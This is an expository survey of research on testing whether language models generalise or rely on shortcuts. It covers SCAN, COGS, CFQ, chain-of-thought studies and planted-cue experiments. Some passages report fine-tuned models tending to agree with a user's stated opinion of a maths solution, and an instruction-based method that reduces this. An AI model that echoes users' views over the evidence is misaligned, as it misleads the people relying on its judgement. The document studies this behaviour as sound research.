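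A named property, such as sentence length, may have nothing to do with the model's failures. In one of Larson and Shah's experiments on film reviews, training sentences averaged 7.2 words and test sentences 15.3. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, yet the sentiment model lost no accuracy. From this result alone, the researchers might have called the model robust. But its accuracy fell by 29.1 points on another split of the same dataset, which held out sentences far from the average representation.

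When researchers don't know what might go wrong, latent-feature splits are the most powerful of these methods but the least informative about causes. Likelihood splits produce smaller drops in performance, but researchers can trace part of each drop to length, rare words or complex queries. Bias-amplified splits are the best choice for testing whether a training method can overcome a shortcut, because they change the evidence for the shortcut and keep the test examples fixed.

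Methods that find their own test examples have settings that can greatly change the result. Larson and Shah tried an extension of the minority-label split on 12 text, image and audio datasets. Varying the number of clusters from 5 to 200 changed the drop in accuracy by a median of 15.9 points. With 31 methods to choose from as well, a researcher could easily find a split that makes a model look good or bad. Larson and Shah advise reporting the random-split score next to the score from any other split, along with the method, its settings and the random seeds.

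## Training and test sets generated from a grammar

If a model fails on rare sentences in a split of natural data, the training data may have given it no way to learn the words they use. A designer who generates the data from a grammar can rule this out by holding out a combination of words while making sure that each part of it appears in training. The grammar also determines the correct answer to each example, so there are no annotation errors.

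Most generated splits test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. A model might instead memorise fragments of the training examples and join them. This shortcut works on a random split, where nearly every fragment of a test example also occurs in training, but it should fail on a combination that the designer has held out.

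### SCAN: translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, and the whole sequence must be right. Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
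2. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" reverses the order of the two parts, so the correct output is the eight actions for "walk around left" followed by the three for "jump opposite left".

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then output the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations on each split. The table shows the average accuracy of whichever configuration did best.

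| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

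The networks had much more evidence about turning left than about jumping, although the "turn left" and "jump" splits look alike. They saw the action LTURN in many sequences, because it also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", but they saw JUMP only as the complete answer to "jump". Even on the "turn left" split, there were odd errors, and one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

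The "jump" split may be too demanding, because nothing in its training data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", which people know from English. Lake and Baroni therefore added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn how "jump" combines with other words, but they needed many examples, whereas a learner using a general rule would need very few.

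*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake, Baroni and a colleague later criticised their own splits and built new ones from words that were each familiar in combination with other words, such as those in "jump around right". They again concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

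Some of the errors on the length split came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to write the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) reports that a specialised architecture had by then solved the splits that hold out a single word, but that there had been little progress on length.

Large language models have since solved SCAN with help from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts to show a version of GPT-3 how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. With 14 worked examples, the model scored at least 99% on every split, including length. Because the prompt supplied the method, this result doesn't show that a model would discover it from ordinary training examples.

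### COGS: new sentence structures

SCAN covers only a small part of English grammar, so Kim and Linzen built COGS to test a wider range of constructions. A model takes an English sentence and outputs a formula for its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula represents a hedgehog, a particular cake and an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 examples of each of 21 held-out cases, which fall into five groups.

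| What is new | Example in training | Example in the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| A word's grammatical role | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| The role of a longer phrase | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
| The depth of nesting | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor" |
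| The construction a verb appears in | "The crocodile blessed William" | "A muffin was blessed" |
| The part a noun plays in an event | "The cobra helped a dog" | "The cobra froze" |

In the last row, the cobra is the subject both times, but it performs the helping and undergoes the freezing. A model can assign these roles correctly only by taking the verb into account.

Kim and Linzen trained three small models from scratch, five times each. One was a Transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models. The other two were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. All three scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences from the training distribution. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM that reads from left to right 32%, and the LSTM that reads in both directions 16%, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across training runs.

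These averages combine two very different results. In 18 of the 21 cases, the sentence structure is familiar and only the word in a certain position is new. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes these cases as filling in fixed templates. The other three cases need a new structure, either a longer phrase as subject or one of two kinds of deeper nesting. Accuracy on those three was at or near zero. A model could therefore score 86% on COGS without handling any new structure.

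Kim and Linzen also gave the models 100 examples of each held-out word instead of one, which raised accuracy on the word cases but not on the structural ones. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better overall.

Deeply nested sentences are also long, so length could explain some of the failures. To check this, Kim and Linzen looked at ordinary test sentences with very long formulas. The LSTM got 68% of these right, but only 2% of the sentences with deeper nesting of phrases like "on the table", so length explains little of its failure. The Transformer got only 13% of the long ordinary sentences right, so length is a plausible cause of most of its errors. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas are written also strongly affect scores.

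### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

SCAN and COGS hold out specific combinations that their designers chose. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ overall. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 generated questions, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" A model has to translate each question into a database query.

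In CFQ, an atom is one of the 443 rules that generate the data, and a compound is a combination of rules within an example. Keysers and colleagues wanted splits in which the atoms are about equally common on both sides while the compounds differ as much as possible. They measured both with the Chernoff coefficient:

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖᵃ qₖ¹⁻ᵃ

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. Divergence is 0 if the two sets have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, *a* is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, *a* is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs.

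Suppose a small dataset has two question forms ("Who...?" and "Did...?") and two verbs ("direct" and "produce"). These four parts are the atoms, and each pairing of a form with a verb is a compound.

| Compound | Share of training set (p) | Share of test set (q) | p⁰·¹ × q⁰·⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed...?" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| "Did... produce...?" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| "Who produced...?" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
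| "Did... direct...?" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each question form and each verb appears in half of the questions in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The last column adds up to 0.235, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0.235, or about 0.77.

To see the effect of the small exponent, suppose that only two compounds exist. One makes up 90% of the training set and 10% of the test set, and the other makes up the rest. The compound divergence is then

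1 − (0.9⁰·¹ × 0.1⁰·⁹ + 0.1⁰·¹ × 0.9⁰·⁹) = 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15.

With an exponent of 0.5 it would be 0.40. The frequencies have changed a great deal, but both compounds appear in the training set, so the split counts as fairly easy under the measure.

Keysers and colleagues built their splits with a program that starts with two empty sets. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. The three hardest splits of CFQ, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. A split that holds out the longest queries has a compound divergence of only 0.18. They also made MCD splits of SCAN.

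| Model | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

All three models stayed above 95% accuracy on random CFQ splits with a tenth of the training examples, so the amount of data was not the obstacle. Across splits with different divergences, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relation between compound divergence and accuracy also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

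Divergence doesn't fully determine how hard a split is. The models scored between 29% and 37% on the first MCD split of CFQ, so they must have done much worse on the other two, although all three have nearly the same divergence. Kim and Linzen add that an MCD split may not correspond to any clear linguistic difference. A researcher can name the construction when a model fails on COGS, but when it fails on an MCD split, the researcher knows only that many combinations were new or rare.

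Later models did far better on CFQ too. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov et al., 2022) extended the prompting method that had solved SCAN. The system analysed the structure of each question, picked relevant worked examples and built the query in stages. It averaged 95% on the three MCD splits, using examples from 1% of the training data.

### DataAlchemy: changing the task, length and format

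These successes relied on models writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used generated data to test whether such reasoning carries over to new problems. In its DataAlchemy environment, a model applies operations to short strings of letters. The operation F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end of the string. Given APPL and the instruction "F1, F2", the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

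Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so that no test material could have appeared in earlier training. They then changed one aspect of the problems at a time.

- **Task.** Models got 100% of the problems right when the pair of operations was the same as in training. When they had seen the other three pairs but not "F1, F1", they got 0.01% right.
- **Length.** Models trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter problem right and none with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to give answers of the length they had seen in training.
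- **Format.** Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more symbols in the problem. Insertions did the most damage.

Model size made little difference to this result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" outside them.

The errors support the narrower conclusion that the models learned a shortcut in the strict sense. In the test on "F1, F1", they nearly always got the intermediate string right, then applied F2 instead of F1. The three training pairs were "F1, F2", "F2, F1" and "F2, F2", so whenever F1 came first, F2 came second. A model could ignore the second instruction in those cases and never make a mistake in training. The shortcut also accounts for the few correct answers, because applying F2 by mistake gives the right result for strings like ANAN. There are 26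 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter ones, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the observed 0.01%.

The design also made some problems unsolvable. In two of the task tests, the models had to apply F2 after training only on F1. Nothing in their training showed what F2 means, so a person with the same training would fail too. Similarly, a model that has seen only four-letter strings has no evidence about whether answers can have other lengths.

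Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error on new data, equal to the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. When the training and test sets share no combinations of operations, that term is larger than the greatest possible error. The bound is therefore consistent with a model failing on such a test but doesn't imply that it will.

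To check whether the results apply to pretrained models, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on DataAlchemy problems. Both reached 100% on familiar pairs of operations. On a new pair made from familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither could solve one-step problems, and on three-step problems they scored 0% and 0.26%. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 training steps of 128 examples each, so the models had learned a fixed template from about three million narrow examples. The scores show that pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning this shortcut, but they are little evidence of how the models reason without such fine-tuning.

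### Replies and later results

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke raises three objections to the DataAlchemy study. The first is that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and backtracking from mistakes. The second is that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The third is that the study does not compare models with people, who also reason badly on unfamiliar problems. The current version of the study partly addresses the second objection by including much larger models. The other two still apply, although failing at a simple computation would be a serious weakness in a reasoning system too.

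More varied training data can produce the opposite result. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences of two to six operations. Each of the six available operations replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table. They put 80% of the possible sequences in the training set, so each operation appeared next to many others. Models that wrote out the intermediate strings were almost perfect on unseen sequences of the same length, but models trained to give only the final answer scored zero.

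The step-by-step models did worse the more the training and test sets differed in where each operation appeared in the sequence. DataAlchemy's task test is an extreme case of this difference, because F1 never followed F1 in training. The step-by-step models also did well only on sequences close in length to those they had trained on.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that a new sequence of operations can be equivalent to one seen in training. Sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking that letter first and then sorting. A model that gives only final answers can learn one sequence and appear to generalise to the other. On a second set of operations, where such overlaps were common, these models scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. Similarly, in DataAlchemy, models trained only on "F1, F2" got every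 final answer right on "F2, F1" because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result, but they gave the wrong intermediate string each time.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, explain mathematically why writing out steps can help. Suppose a model solves a problem in T steps and writes *k* tokens at each. If Rᵢ is its expected error on step *i* taken alone, then

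error on the whole problem ≤ c × k × (R₁ + R₂ + ... + R_T),

where c doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model that has learned each step well can therefore solve a chain it has never seen, though small errors add up in long chains. The result assumes that each step looks like the steps in training and that the model's text contains everything the next step needs. In their experiments, models generalised to longer and new combinations, and keeping track of the current state in writing was crucial.

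Results from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, are mixed. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a Transformer trained on problems of at most four steps solved every test problem, including those with up to 11 steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models generalised to problems with more numbers and to arithmetic expressions with new structures, but some structures remained difficult.

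Training on separate skills seems less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but mostly failed on problems that combine two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for operations on data structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to three- to five-part problems only if its earlier training had included some two-part ones. The paper notes that this is in tension with another study, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. Most of these results suggest that models need to practise combining skills, but they don't establish how much practice is enough.

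### From artificial languages to ordinary text

In ordinary text, unlike in SCAN, a common verb appears in thousands of contexts, so a model seldom has to work out its use from a single one. New words are an exception, and Lake and Baroni tested one in a small English–French translation system. They added the invented sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times, then asked for translations of eight new sentences, such as "he is not daxy". The system got one right, compared with all eight for "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions. As with "jump", the variety of contexts mattered more than the number of repetitions.

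COGS is closer to English, since its sentence types account for 70% to 80% of the sentences in a study of five collections of real text. But a model trained on real text would have seen many subjects like "the cake on the table", which COGS deliberately leaves out from its training set. A score of zero on these subjects shows that a small Transformer doesn't infer the general rule from objects alone, but it doesn't predict how often a model trained on ordinary English will misread them. Pretrained models are also harder to test this way, because they may already know the words and structures that a designer meant to hold out.

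Some findings from artificial data reappear in more realistic tasks. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy barely rose when the training set contained no other programs that compute the same function. It rose substantially when the set did contain such programs, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. However, real programs differ in many ways at once, and they do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

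*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that a high score on a finite benchmark cannot prove that a model has learned a rule covering unlimited nesting, because a large enough lookup table would pass the same test. A model that trained on two levels of nesting and handled twelve would still be strong evidence for a general rule, since its training examples could not have filled in such a table. The paper's example of a model without this ability is T5, a pretrained Transformer. After researchers added more deeply nested sentences to its training data, T5 learned to parse nested phrases only down to the depth they had added.

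## Planting a shortcut of known strength in the training data

Experimenters can choose what to leave out of the training data, as in a generated split, but they can also add a cue that has nothing to do with the task and usually agrees with the label. For example, they could add an exclamation mark to 95% of the positive reviews in a dataset and 5% of the negative ones. They would then know what the shortcut is and how often it works, whereas nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a natural dataset.

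After training a model on such data, the experimenter tests it on new examples, varying only the planted cue. Suppose there are two labels, and the cue agrees with the label in a proportion p of the training examples. In a matched test, the cue agrees with the label as often as in training. In a balanced test, it agrees half the time, so it gives no information about the label. In a reversed test, it agrees in a proportion 1 − p of the examples and usually points to the wrong label. All three tests can use the same underlying examples, so a lower score can't come from harder examples, as it can when the data are split by length or likelihood.

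### Estimating how often a model follows the shortcut

Model A, the invented model that follows a shortcut on 40% of inputs, scores 92% on the matched test when p is 0.95, 74% on the balanced test and 56% on the reversed one. An experimenter who sees only these scores can recover the 40%. Let w be the share of inputs on which a model follows the shortcut, and q its accuracy on the rest. Then

matched = wp + (1 − w)q

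reversed = w(1 − p) + (1 − w)q

Subtracting the second line from the first removes q and leaves w(2p − 1), so

w = (matched − reversed) / (2p − 1).

For Model A, this is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. The division matters because the same model has a smaller gap when the shortcut is weaker. With p at 0.75, the gap would be only 20 points.

The estimate assumes that there are two labels. Like the original calculation for Model A, it also assumes that the model follows the shortcut equally often whether the shortcut is right or wrong, and that its accuracy on the remaining inputs is the same in both cases. The balanced score can't be used to check these assumptions, because it falls halfway between the other two scores for any model that has one fixed accuracy where the shortcut is right and another where it is wrong. The formula always gives the difference between those two accuracies, which are 94% and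 54% for Model A, but interpreting w as a share of inputs depends on the assumptions.

That reading fails if a model blends the cue with the real content. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe an ideal classifier that does this. Its log-odds for label 1, ln(P / (1 − P)), are

log-odds from the content + ln [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)],

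where s is the value of the cue. If p is 0.95, the second term is 2.94 or −2.94. When the cue is wrong, the content prevails only if it would justify more than 95% confidence by itself. Suppose the content always points to the right label and is that clear in 60% of examples. The classifier then gets every example right where the cue agrees with the label and 60% where it doesn't, so w is 0.4, although the cue influences every prediction. On an easier test set, where 90% of examples are that clear, w would be 0.1 for the same classifier.

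In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) put a marker word before each MNLI hypothesis and varied how reliably it indicated the label. They measured the performance gap between a matched test and one with random markers, and the correlation between a model's predictions and those of a classifier that always follows the marker. Both measures rose quickly for an ordinary classifier as the marker became more reliable.

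### How strong is strong?

With more than two labels, we can estimate w by dividing the difference between the scores on two tests by the difference in how often the cue is right in them. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) report scores we can use for this in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, which has three labels, with a marker word that indicated the correct label in 80% of training examples. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in different parts of the training data.

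| Training | Marker right in 80% of test examples | Right in 33% | Never right | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 0.18 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 0.11 |
| No markers in training | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 0.01 |

The last model had never seen the markers, so its estimate should be zero, and the 0.01 it got shows roughly how noisy the estimates are. Models trained in the ordinary way relied on the markers clearly but modestly. Dranker and colleagues point out that BERT can get about 90% of SNLI right from the sentences alone, so the marker was a less reliable cue than the sentences.

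They got the opposite result in a toy task with strings of letters, where they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. The true rule was then right 75% of the time, and the planted shortcut was right 85% of the time. A small network scored 85.3% in training and 0% on a test where the shortcut was always wrong. The strength of a planted shortcut is therefore relative to how well a model can learn the real task.

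The cue's prominence in the input also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with one core feature and one shortcut. What the model learned changed when the shortcut's strength in the input, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeded the core feature's strength. To cross this threshold, the shortcut must be 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at p = 0.95 and twice as strong at p = 0.75.

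### Opinions and gender as planted shortcuts

Matton and colleagues used all three tests on two tasks. In one, a language model judges whether a worked solution to a maths problem is correct. Each input ends with a sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect, or is unsure. In training, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect", and the rest were split equally between the other two opinions. In the other task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Where the original biographies included too few examples of a combination of job and gender, Claude Opus rewrote some to change the person's gender.

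The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows their average AUROC (50% is chance) after training on the answers only.

| Task | Training | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Planted shortcut | 96.4 | 58.3 | 7.7 |
| Maths | Balanced data | 78.6 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Maths | No fine-tuning | 94.8 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Biographies | Planted shortcut | 99.2 | 79.3 | 37.8 |
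| Biographies | Balanced data | 95.6 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Biographies | No fine-tuning | 81.4 | 78.9 | 76.2 |

Planting the shortcut had very different effects in the two tasks. On maths, the untuned models already had a gap of 84 points between the matched and reversed tests, because they tended to agree with the user. Fine-tuning raised it only to 89. On biographies, fine-tuning raised the gap from 5 points to 61, so the planted data caused nearly all of it.

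The correction that gives the paper its name works on a trained model:

1. An editor program makes a copy of the test example with each possible value of the shortcut. A maths solution, for instance, gets all three opinions in turn.
2. The model makes a prediction for each copy.
3. The program averages the predictions, either equally or with more weight on copies that the model finds more probable. A procedure called Select-CTTA chooses between the two kinds of average with three checks that need no labels.

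The next table gives accuracy on the reversed test before and after Select-CTTA for models trained on either the whole text of each example or only the answer.

| Task | Trained on | Before | After | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Whole text | 5.9% | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Maths | Answer only | 6.4% | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Biographies | Whole text | 29.2% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
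| Biographies | Answer only | 38.6% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

A model that always followed the planted rule would get 5% of the reversed test right, so the maths models followed it almost always. Matton and colleagues report accuracy only for the reversed test, but we can estimate w by taking q from the models trained on balanced data. This gives a w of about 0.98 for maths and between 0.59 and 0.70 for biographies. The difference could arise without the models giving more weight to opinions than to gender, because an ideal blending classifier overrules the cue only when the content justifies 95% confidence. That must be rare in maths, where balanced training reaches 57% to 72% accuracy, and more common in biographies, where it reaches 86%.

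The correction nearly matches balanced training on biographies, but on maths it leaves the answer-only models close to guessing. This is partly because the researchers paired both "correct" and "unsure" with correct solutions 95% of the time, so two of the three copies push the model towards "correct". If a solution gave no evidence either way, the ideal classifier's predictions for the three copies would average (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05) / 3, or 65% in favour of "correct". The corrected models' AUROC of 67.6% doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it is a better measure of how well they can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

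Removing a shortcut also lowers performance on tests where the shortcut works. On the matched maths test, the correction lowered AUROC from 96.4% to 67.6%. Researchers should test a method on balanced and matched data as well as reversed data, because it could do well on the reversed test just by using the shortcut backwards.

### Training data that fit two rules equally well

If the planted cue always agrees with the label (p = 1), the cue and the intended rule both fit the training data perfectly. Researchers then test the model on examples where the two disagree to see which one it follows.

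Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used this design to test how pretraining changes RoBERTa's preferences. They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". Sentences with label 0 have neither. The test includes sentences such as "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", which has the right verb form but no "the". The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the labels given by the linguistic rule, so 1 means the model always follows that rule and −1 means it always follows the surface rule.

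Warstadt and colleagues first trained each model on each feature alone and discarded results for features it failed to learn, because a model can't rely on a feature it can't detect. They also replaced up to 1% of the training data with counterexamples, sentences on which only the linguistic rule gives the right label.

| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
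|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Around 0%, though the surface rule still often won |

Most models could detect most of the linguistic features after little pretraining, but they needed far more before they preferred those features. The final step in the table is less certain than the others because the kind of text changed along with the amount. The 30-billion-word model is the public version of RoBERTa, which was trained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used for the smaller models.

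The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred a rule based on whether a sentence was in title case. Factors other than the amount of text can also change a model's preference. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a contest in pretraining with small amounts of text, reports mostly negative scores on the same tasks, but ELC-BERT, which has a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average.

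### Ease of extraction and counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which rule a model will adopt. They measured how easily a model can extract a feature by the feature's minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit its value for every example using a classifier that learns as the examples are sent. A feature takes fewer bits if the classifier learns it quickly. They then divided the shortcut's MDL by the true feature's MDL, so a higher ratio means the true feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut.

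The first experiments used a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 occurs. When the true rule was whether the number 1 occurs, which is about as easy, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the true rule was whether the first and last numbers match, which had a minimum description length (MDL) about 1,000 times that of the shortcut, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

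Lovering and colleagues tested pretrained models on generated English sentences, using 20 pairs of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples to the shortcut with which a model reached an F-score above 0.99. The easier the rule was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier than the shortcut, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

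Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. Part of the correlation between the two may also come from how they measured ease of extraction. For the English sentences, they estimated the MDL of the true feature by training a model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with the shortcut alone, which is the same distinction that counterexamples teach a model to make.

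*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a reason why the two factors work together. It treats learning as compression, in which a learner minimises the total bits needed to describe a rule and then the data given that rule. Suppose a shortcut is wrong in 5% of examples and takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the true rule. Recording where the shortcut fails takes about 0.29 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description up to about 3,500 examples, after which the true rule gives the shorter one.

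More recent work calls the two factors predictivity and availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the share of examples in which a feature matches the label, which is p in the planted design. It notes that availability is much harder to define, because researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. The title of *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) suggests that the same bias extends beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

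Instructions can also influence which rule a model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0 to 2. The test data reversed this link. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts to rate reviews mentioning ambiance higher, and left it out at test time. The best instruction of this kind recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt.

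They found a similar effect with Gemma 2B, using maths problems where the user always proposed the right answer. A model could fit these data either by checking the answer or by agreeing with the user. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, but telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct was much less effective.

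### Planted and natural shortcuts

Natural shortcuts can be as reliable as planted ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that in SNLI, the words "nobody is" go with one label in every case, "no one" in 93% and "is sleeping" in 86%. But each of these phrases appears in only some examples, whereas experimenters often plant a cue in all of them. The overlap rule that HANS targets covers only 0.6% of MNLI's training examples. Dranker and colleagues call the share of examples that contain a cue its prevalence and found that it affects how well IRM works, so results from experiments with a cue in every example may not hold for a rare cue.

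Planted cues also differ from many natural ones in how they relate to the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label associated with the feature. Both are low for a planted "!!". Removing "not" from a hypothesis, however, often changes the correct answer, though the word's presence alone doesn't determine that answer. Word overlap is similar, since replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually breaks the entailment.

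We can't build a reversed test for negation by adding and deleting "not", the way we can with an exclamation mark, because those edits should change a good model's answer. Researchers have to keep the feature and change the words around it, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of examples with high word overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% right on examples from MNLI and 56.2% on examples from HANS, whose sentences include constructions that are rare in MNLI. So the estimate of how much a model relies on overlap depends heavily on which test we choose.

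The best evidence that results from planted shortcuts carry over to natural ones comes from studies that test both. Asael and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with a model that tries each label in turn and picks the one that makes the premise most probable given the hypothesis. This model did not rely on planted markers at any strength. On natural MNLI data, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points on examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, compared with 7.8 for an ordinary BERT classifier. Its resistance to the shortcut carried over, but its overall accuracy was 57%, compared with BERT's 84%.

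Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) got less clear results in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, where they planted a link between grammar and subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in a pattern from another type of fact. It also scored 93% when the researchers replaced key words with antonyms. However, they had deliberately used vague wording, along the lines of "X has an association with Y", so only the pattern indicated which type of fact to supply. A person with the same training might also be unsure what to answer when the pattern changed.

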